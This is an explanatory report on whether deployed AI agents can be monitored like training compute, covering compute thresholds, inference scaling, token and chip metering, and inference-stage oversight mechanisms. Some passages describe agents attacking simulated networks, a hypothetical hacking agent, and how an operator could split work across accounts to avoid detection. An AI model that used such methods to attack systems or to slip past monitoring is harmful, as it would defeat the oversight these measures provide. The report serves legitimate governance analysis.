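# Can the activity of AI agents be monitored the way training compute is?

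## How training compute is monitored, and how agents in use differ

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with software that applies them to text. During training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic on specialised chips, and both are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and companies charge for use by the token.

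An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an agent can search an airline's site for flights to Lisbon, pick a seat and pay. Each request to act through other software, such as running code, opening a page or making a payment, is a tool call. The model usually runs remotely, and the user's software sends it requests through an API, an interface for programs. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the model provider. It owns its chips or rents them from a compute provider. The person or organisation that puts the agent to work is the deployer.

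Governments have so far overseen advanced AI mainly at the training stage. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer takes on legal duties. But an agent does harm through its tools, mostly after training is over. Whether regulators could monitor agents in use in a similar way depends first on what made training possible to monitor.

### Why training compute suits regulation

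Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is an appealing target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such clusters sit in industrial buildings that can cover several football fields and need permits and grid connections. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Each chip does one customer's work at a time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model without limit. Operations are quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and the chips' speeds are known. Few firms make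 the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

The timing of training also makes it easier to monitor. Training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to *Recital 112* in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A developer therefore knows well before the end of a run, and often before the start, that it will cross a given compute threshold.

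A satellite picture of a data centre does not show which models run inside it. Sastry and colleagues note that to learn this, a regulator needs the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, and to separate AI work from other work.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model. For a standard language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the total is roughly

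C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost, which adds four. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those P is the active number. A model with 300 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about

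6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's older A100. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP. By the same calculation, the larger example, a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would occupy 20,000 H100s for about 32 days at the peak speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for that chip, which gives an idea of what could be seen from outside. The two methods use different records, so an auditor with access to both sets could use one method to check the other.

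Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token. (This leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text.) The example model uses 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An agent that processes a million tokens in a long task uses 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about what one H100 could do in twenty minutes at the same utilisation, although a model of this size needs several chips to hold it. About 45 million such tasks would use as much compute as the training run. In general, inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For widely used systems, the running total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article.

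The formulas do not define what counts as training. The European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private text samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. Developers can exclude safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. The last exclusion is significant because a small model can inherit much of a large model's ability, yet the small model's total leaves out the computation used to train the large one.

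### What the thresholds trigger, and who does the counting

The AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. A model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language counts as general-purpose, according to European Commission guidance, and its provider must supply documentation and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model under *Article 55*, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

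In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered computing clusters with fast internal networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

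The state rules may not last, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The right level for a federal threshold is also disputed. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ would catch small developers, because leading models now take around 10²⁷. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold falls further below the compute used for leading models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using any such threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and setting up a procedure for updating it.

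All these regimes rely heavily on what developers report. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can designate a model that nobody has reported, but it has to learn of the model first. Under the guidelines, providers may use any estimation method that is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30 percent. This margin hardly matters for a run far above the threshold, but a developer whose true figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵ could report 0.95 × 10²⁵ in good faith and stay below it.

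Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that none has an independent technical means of checking the reported figures. Sastry and colleagues had written that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". The two claims are compatible because chips, electricity bills and cloud invoices provide evidence that an inspector could use, but no government has yet set up such inspections.

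The EU has come closest to monitoring training compute. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Evaluations test what a model can do, not how many operations went into training it. To check that number, the Commission mainly requests documents from the provider. Training oversight therefore relies on providers' declarations, though training compute is physical enough that a serious lie would be hard to hide. This standard is lower than the word "monitoring" suggests, but it is the fair one for judging agent oversight.

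### What changes when an agent is at work

No threshold in these laws counts inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls the EU, US and UK instruments "silent" on inference. That description fits the thresholds better than the obligations, since a provider whose model exceeds the EU threshold must keep reporting serious incidents for as long as the model is in use. But incident reports are filed after the harm, and they don't cover the millions of tasks that went well or whose damage nobody noticed.

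The four properties apply only partly to agents. Inference as a whole requires physical hardware, as training does, and uses more of it. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its machine-learning workload. A regulator can see the data centres that do this work but cannot pick out one agent in them, because a single copy of a frontier model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips that serve many customers at once. If the model stays with a provider, the provider can exclude a user by closing the account, but this no longer works once anyone can download the model.

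Quantity loses more of its value than any other property when monitoring moves from training to agents in use. Providers already count tokens for billing, but the count is little guide to danger. In training, more computation has generally meant a more capable model, though extra computation at inference now loosens that link. In use, as Sastry and colleagues put it, "some inferences will be significantly more impactful than others". An agent may use exactly the same number of tokens to pay a fraudster as to pay a supplier.

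Sastry and colleagues saw this as a reason to keep regulating development. They expected rules on deployment too, but doubted that anyone could reliably find every deployment of a model, especially after it was stolen or publicly released. They also worried that even a small deployment could do great harm, such as by designing a pathogen. This is a strong argument against relying on deployment rules alone, but it does not show that monitoring the deployments one can find is useless.

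Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, took up that remaining task. By visibility they mean "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They start from the company that runs an agent and serves it to users, usually the model provider, because it can already see everything that goes into the agent and comes out. The operator of a tool, a bank or a booking site for instance, sees only the requests that reach it. Chan and colleagues propose three measures:

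- **Agent identifiers** travel with an agent's outputs and tell the other side that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. On a request to a website, the identifier could be a line in the header. It could also point to an "agent card" with the agent's permissions, its test results and the people answerable for it.
- **Real-time monitoring** is automated screening of an agent's activity as it happens, so that the company running it can pause or block an action. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a forbidden tool, and it can work without storing what it screens.
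- **Activity logs** record chosen inputs and outputs for later use. Investigators need them to trace a harm to its cause, and researchers need them for effects that build up too slowly for any alarm.

Each of the three makes up for gaps in the others. A bank that receives a fraudulent payment order from an agent needs the identifier to find out which company runs the agent. The company can then stop the agent and search the log for the instruction that led to the order. Without the log, it may never learn whether the user, the model or a malicious web page was at fault.

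Chan and colleagues stop short of recommending immediate adoption, largely because of privacy. When agents handle people's shopping, correspondence and paperwork, a record of an agent's activity is nearly a record of its user's. A report of training compute may expose a company's trade secrets, but it contains no information about private individuals.

Monitoring training and monitoring agents also differ in scale. Ansari observes that checks on training customers cover large, identifiable clients who commit to long jobs, while checks at the inference stage cover large numbers of small requests, many of them written by other programs. The comparison below uses the example model and gives the agent a million-token task.

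| | A large training run | One task by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | A small number of frontier runs a year | Millions of tasks, each made up of many API requests |
| Size | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 15 million chip-hours | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 20 chip-minutes |
| Duration | Weeks to months, planned in advance | Seconds to hours, sometimes days, often with no notice |
| Number of actors | Tens of developers at the frontier | Up to hundreds of millions of users, plus the businesses that deploy agents |
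| What an observer sees | From outside: buildings, chips and power draw. From the developer: a reported total | From outside: ordinary web traffic. At the tool: requests to that tool. At the model provider: all text and tool calls that pass through its systems |
| What it reveals about people | Almost nothing; mainly the developer's commercial plans | Potentially messages, files, purchases, health and work |

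## Whether training compute still predicts what a model can do

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more computation are also more capable, which has generally been true. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared language models on two benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that scores rose with training compute, although newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount. The comparison leaves out many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because the research group Epoch AI had no estimates of their training compute. The gap matters because o1 drew wide attention to another way of raising performance.

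### Spending computation on the answer

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes a reasoning trace before it answers, breaking the problem into steps and correcting its own mistakes. OpenAI published a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, at different amounts of inference compute. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised accuracy from around 20 percent to around 80 percent, with no further training.

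Researchers call this inference scaling. Besides longer reasoning, it includes repeated sampling, in which a developer or user runs the model many times on the same problem and keeps the best answer. Repeated sampling works well when a computer can check each answer, for example by running a program against a set of tests. Agents can also use new information from each tool call, such as an error message or a search result, in their next attempt.

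Agents can use large token budgets. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on narrow hacking exercises, the models solved about 8 percent of the exercises only with 10 million tokens or more. Some exercises took up to 50 million. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, agents attacked two simulated networks, one of them a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no particular skill from the person running the agent.

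### Ord's two arguments

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, set out what this could mean for regulation in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). One of Ord's arguments concerns models already in use. Earlier research had suggested that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Ord condensed this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

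effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform close to the level of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The European and Californian thresholds lie between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, so the model would fall below both while performing like a model above them. No company could afford that much inference for all its customers, but someone with a few important tasks might. According to Ord, the main obstacle is that many techniques reach a plateau where further inference adds nothing.

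The other argument concerns a method that developers can use inside the laboratory, called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model think at length about many problems, trains a new model to give the same answers without the thinking, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, by searching through possible moves and then training itself to predict what the search would find. Within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

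Inference of this kind does count as training compute under the EU rules, but Ord is concerned about when oversight begins. Ord interprets the AI Act's threshold as requiring oversight only once a model goes on the EU market, so a company could make large advances that nobody outside knew of. A developer planning a European release has to notify the Commission earlier, but a notice about compute reveals little about what the model has learned to do. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act also covers most internal use, and adds that nobody has worked out how the resulting duties would apply to inference.

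Ord first wrote that inference scaling could "break" the strategy of compute thresholds, but eight months later, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) wrote only that it would "complicate" the strategy. Ord pointed out that heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. No laboratory was known to have made the distillation loop work for language models, which Ord thought "should give pause".

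### A test on public data

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks Ord's argument about deployed models against benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a ban would achieve little if users could compensate for less training by using more compute at inference.

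The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and most of the training-compute figures were estimates from Epoch AI. The main analysis used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by number of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Ruiloba Portilla repeated this for models grouped by training compute, and then by half-year of release, to produce a set of curves to compare.

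In every half-year, the curves flatten as models use more tokens. Newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they can use more tokens before the gains stop. Models with more training compute also score higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that top performance requires both training and inference compute, and that training thresholds remain useful.

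Two limitations weaken this evidence a little. The curves compare different models rather than following one model as its budget grows, so part of the flattening may come from mediocre models that write at great length. Heavily trained models also tend to be recent, so they benefit from better data and methods as well as more compute.

A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids both problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger took about nine times as much compute to train (4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 5.5 × 10²³). The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests,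 the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it to catch up. Each gain was measured between only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the general pattern is more reliable than the factor of five.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

How much extra inference makes up for a tenfold cut in training? Ruiloba Portilla's answer is roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The measurements behind it give a lower figure. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million:

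1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log₁₀ 14.4 ≈ 1.16

The required increase in inference compute is therefore a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ord's rule of thumb implies 1.4 orders of magnitude (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4), but these data do not. Substituting inference for training thus takes less inference compute than Ruiloba Portilla states, which slightly weakens the case for thresholds.

Generating 14.4 times as many tokens with a smaller model takes less than 14.4 times the FLOP, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. To get the most from their training compute, developers usually split a tenfold increase evenly between parameters and data, which makes the model about 3.2 times larger. If the two groups of models differed by that much, 14.4 times the tokens would take only about 4.6 times the FLOP. The gpt-oss models are closer in size, with 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion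 active parameters, and at their ratio the same increase in tokens would take about ten times the FLOP. Five to ten times as much inference compute therefore seems to have replaced nine-tenths of the training compute, at one score on one test.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, had reached a similar result by studying techniques one at a time. They estimated that repeated sampling, with a filter to pick out good answers, saves one order of magnitude of training compute but requires 1.5 orders more inference compute. For techniques in general, they expected the same saving to require somewhat more than one extra order of inference compute. Combining techniques could save two or three orders of training compute. They expected the largest savings on tasks where a computer can check answers easily and failed attempts do no harm. On those tasks,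 six extra orders of inference compute might replace three orders of training compute.

The trade works "only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude", according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Ord's jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ would use all of that span. A jump that large is most plausible for tasks that software can check, and unlikely to hold for a model's abilities in general. This should reassure regulators only a little, because Villalobos and Atkinson counted hacking among the tasks that might qualify.

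### Agents and the missing plateau

Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks consist mostly of questions with definite answers, and the analysis does not cover repeated sampling. Agents with tools behave differently. In the simulated network attacks, AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. AISI describes a roughly constant gain in success rate for every doubling of the token budget. Returns still diminish, because each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

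*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers an even wider range of budgets, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks as their budgets rose, but in the later part of the range each doubling produced a smaller gain.

How much extra compute helps depends largely on whether the agent can tell how it is doing. It helped most where an agent could run its code or try out an attack and see the result. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all the models AISI tested levelled off within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Extra compute also does little for an agent with the wrong plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents set to improve other models through further training. Extra tokens brought clear gains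 on easier tests, but on harder ones that called for a new strategy, the agents mostly refined the one they had started with.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the full AISI study, found that newer generations of models usually achieve more with large inference budgets. If the ability to use inference comes from training, this supports thresholds, because extra inference should not overturn the ranking of models. But it also undermines them, because a test with a small budget understates what a model can do, and the shortfall may grow with each generation.

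### The case against relying on thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because better data and methods had made small models much stronger. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. The training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen, though these comparisons exaggerate the drop because a small model may have trained on far more text.

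Hooker's other objections also apply to agents. Training FLOP leaves out computation spent at inference. It also describes a single model, whereas many products combine several models with search and other tools. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that enhancements such as tools and better prompting typically improve results on relevant benchmarks as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Developing an enhancement takes a one-time amount of compute that is less than 10 percent of what pre-training used, and often less than 0.1 percent. Hooker proposed adjusting the threshold each year to the distribution of new models, and replacing compute alone with a risk index that combines several measures. The Commission has since settled some of Hooker's questions about how to count compute. But the developer calculates the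 total before customers add their own tools, so no counting rule can include those tools.

In *The Inference Gap*, a poster presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Caparelli Piochi goes further and argues that deployment has "superseded" regulation centred on training. The main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. It took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold. This shows that a threshold can miss a leading model. It is weaker evidence that inference has replaced training, because both models reason at length and o1's training compute is not public, so DeepSeek may have just trained more efficiently.

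Caparelli Piochi also describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold. Tested alone on a standard budget, the model scores below the level that evaluators consider dangerous. Its deployer then lets it run code and search the web. The agent maps a target's weak points, tries one attack after another and looks up newly published vulnerabilities. Neither the training total nor the pre-release test would have revealed the risk. AISI's hacking results make the scenario plausible, since its agents also succeeded on some tasks only after millions of tokens of trial and error.

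The poster states that a single task can involve hundreds of model calls and that "aggregate inference compute can far exceed" the training budget. The second claim is true of a popular model's total use, but not of a single task. Five hundred calls of 100,000 tokens each come to 50 million tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, inference compute would exceed training compute only after nearly a million such tasks.

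One could reply to both critics that the underlying model still limits what tools and inference can achieve. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) accept that many of the best-known agents ran on models at or near the frontier. One was Google's Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if the best models stay ahead. One of their examples is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which matched OpenAI's normally much stronger o3-mini by using a new inference technique.

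Training compute still sorts models roughly by capability. A regulator can expect a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to outperform one from the same year trained with 10²⁴ on most tasks, if both get the same amount of compute to run on. The order is less reliable for models within a factor of ten of each other, for models from different years, and for tasks with checkable answers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds based on this rough ordering, but only as "one tool among many". Once someone deploys a model as an agent, its abilities also depend on its tools and on how long it may work, and training compute doesn't measure either.

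Developers can close part of this gap by testing models with large budgets and realistic tools, as Ord and Caparelli Piochi recommend. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, an option that Ord notes is missing from California's law. Capability tests still give only a lower bound, because users can run a model with a larger budget than the tester did, and the newest models AISI tested were reaching higher scores at budgets above 100 million tokens.

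### Why a threshold on inference would be hard to set

If training compute misses what happens when a model is used, legislators might add a second threshold, so that any task using more than a certain amount of inference compute would trigger extra duties. Ord saw a basic difficulty with this approach, which is that existing thresholds identify dangerous models, while this one would depend on what each user was doing with the model.

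A fixed limit would also go out of date quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, Epoch AI reports, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. A run that scored this well would have exceeded a limit of 20 million tokens in April but not in December. A limit in FLOP might last somewhat longer, since the newer model costs more per token and the total price fell only about threefold. But a stronger model still achieves more with the same number of tokens or FLOP, so a sensible limit would have to vary from model to model.

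A limit per task also depends on what counts as one task. *When Agents Slow Down* found that past a certain point, several sessions achieve more than one long session with the same total number of tokens. A user who split up a job to stay under the limit might therefore get better results than one who did not. Caparelli Piochi's proposal that providers declare the maximum reasoning allowed per call has a similar weakness, because an agent can make hundreds of calls.

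An agent that uses a lot of inference is usually doing a long task. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise predictably with the time a human expert would take, according to The Decoder. A company moving an old payroll system to a new programming language could use far more inference than a criminal looking for one flaw in it. Goemans and colleagues considered having cloud providers watch for unusual spikes in inference, and chose the search for software vulnerabilities as a promising case. Even there, they doubted that the amount of inference needed for misuse would keep standing out.

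## Measuring inference, and checking the measurements from outside

Companies already measure inference closely because they charge for it. The model provider counts tokens, the compute provider counts the hours customers use its chips, and the building's electricity meter records the chips' total power draw. A regulator could ask for any of these figures without setting a limit on them. Measurements taken further from the agent cover more activity but reveal less about any one task.

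### Tokens at the model provider

When a program sends a request to a model, the provider returns a usage record along with the answer. Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four report the input and output tokens of each request. They also count reasoning tokens separately. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the reasoning trace but reports how many tokens the full trace took.

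Converting tokens into FLOP also requires the model's number of active parameters. Developers of closed models seldom publish it, so an outsider with the usage records can count the tokens but only guess at the FLOP.

Agents also make the token count itself ambiguous. A model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent normally sends the whole history of its task each time. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and each adds 10,000 tokens to the history. The history ends at 1 million tokens, but the requests together contain

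10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50.5 million tokens.

Providers avoid most of the repeated work with a cache, which stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. With a perfect cache, the example model with 300 billion active parameters processes only the million new tokens, using about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Without a cache, the same task would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, fifty times as much. A reporting rule would have to specify whether cached tokens count. Providers could comply either way, because they record cached tokens separately for billing.

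According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, agent sessions reuse an extremely high share of earlier text and launch short-lived sub-agents in bursts. SemiAnalysis describes this pattern for testing hardware, but a provider could also use it to tell agent sessions from human chats without reading their content.

Ansari also considers a finer signal for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A log of which groups of parameters, called experts, were active might distinguish coding from mathematics or factual recall. None of the four vendors gives customers such a log. Even a perfect log would not distinguish an agent fixing a security flaw from one exploiting it, because both are writing code.

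### Chip-hours and workload type at the compute provider

Cloud companies record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the network connects them, and how much power and bandwidth they use. Ansari's earlier survey, which covers hardware mechanisms, treats these billing records as the most readily available monitoring method. The records show how large a customer's operation is, but they do not cover companies that own their chips, and nobody adds up one customer's use across several clouds.

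Software can also infer the type of work from such data. Researchers have trained classifiers on power draw, network traffic, and processor and memory use. The classifiers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a customer splits a job between providers.

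The 95 percent also refers to telling training from other computing, and there is no such figure for telling one agent's work from another's. The compute provider is badly placed to tell agents apart. If a model provider rents 10,000 chips to serve its users, the compute provider has only one customer, and its records do not show which users' requests the chips handled.

Readings from a meter inside the chip would be harder to falsify than a bill. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the chip's low-level software can access them. Ansari describes a proposal for tamper-resistant security blocks, spread across the chip, that would deduct from a licensed allowance as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.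 No working prototype exists. One estimate is that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of these chips to be in use. The meter would count operations but would not show what they were for.

### Power at the building

Electricity is the easiest of the three to measure from outside and the least specific to AI. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and a climate simulation can draw the same. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

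Power limits how many agents a data centre can run. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf test replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a computer system to find how many agents the system can run at once at an acceptable speed. Multiplying the main result, the number of agents per megawatt, by a data centre's power gives a rough maximum.

How rough the estimate is depends on which models the chips run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the AI hardware that manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027. With today's most capable models, agents running nonstop would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so that is roughly 33 to 170 million agents. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.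 An inspector who knew about every chip in the world, but not which models they ran, could be wrong about the number of agents by a factor of more than ten.

The ceiling is also rising faster than the chips' arithmetic speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The two rates differ because memory and communication between chips, rather than arithmetic, often limit a model's speed. To produce each token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory, and chips that share a large model must exchange data. The index behind the estimate, which Li (2026) presents in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore includes memory and communication. A regulator who tracked only FLOP per second would have understated the year's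 growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

### Large fleets and single tasks

The million-token task, one 45-millionth of the example training run, uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours excluding cooling, enough to boil four litres of water. The 25-megawatt cluster described earlier uses 600,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so nobody could identify the task from electricity use or chip-hours. The model provider would have a record of an account using a million tokens, but it would have similar records for people migrating databases and summarising case law.

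An operator whose fleet of agents ran 100,000 such tasks a day would keep about 1,400 H100s busy around the clock, drawing 1.75 megawatts. An operator renting those chips would be a substantial customer, and one using a model provider's API would use 100 billion tokens a day. Volume could therefore expose a large automated fraud operation, or a company running far more agents than it has declared. The operator could hide by splitting the work among accounts and providers, so it is important to know who is behind each account.

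An alarm based on inference volume, like a limit on inference, would need regular resetting as models become more efficient. No setting would catch an agent that uses only a few thousand tokens to pay a fraudster.

### What exists today

Ansari's *Beyond Training* covers much more than metering. It lists twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage. Six produce evidence about what a system is doing (monitoring), seven give reasons to trust that evidence (verification), and seven restrict what the system can do (enforcement). The paper also rates how ready each mechanism is on a four-level scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a major provider already has a commercial component for it in production. "Near-term" means two to three years of integration work, "requires R&D" means roughly five to ten years, and "speculative" means the mechanism exists only as an idea.

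| | Currently deployable | Near-term | Requires R&D | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | Token counts; reasoning and cache counts; region of service; account identity and request tracing | Workload type from active experts | | Energy and cost per request |
| **Verification** | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; records of retrieved sources; visible reasoning traces | Attestation of the running model | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware certificate for each output | |
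| **Enforcement** | Access licences; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; rules for agents' actions; sandboxes; off-switches | | | |

Fifteen of the twenty are in the first column. The evidence is vendor documentation as of 22 May 2026, which Ansari examined feature by feature for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and more briefly for Amazon. By Ansari's count, twelve of the fifteen have a matching feature at all three closely examined vendors, and the remaining three have one at two of those vendors.

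Ansari stresses that "deployable" here means that a commercial component exists, not that the safeguard is complete. Signed tool calls are an example. When Claude writes a reasoning passage before using a tool, Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature. If the customer later sends the passage back, Anthropic's servers can confirm that Claude wrote it. But a bank that receives a payment order from the agent cannot use that signature to check where the order came from, and no vendor offers a version that third parties can use. Similarly, developers choose what to include in their reports of capability tests, and no one independently confirms them. OpenAI had also scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

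Some of the vendor counts are also generous. The summary table lists all three closely examined vendors as tracking where inference takes place, but according to the text on that mechanism, OpenAI's standard platform doesn't track this and only has a setting for where a project's data reside.

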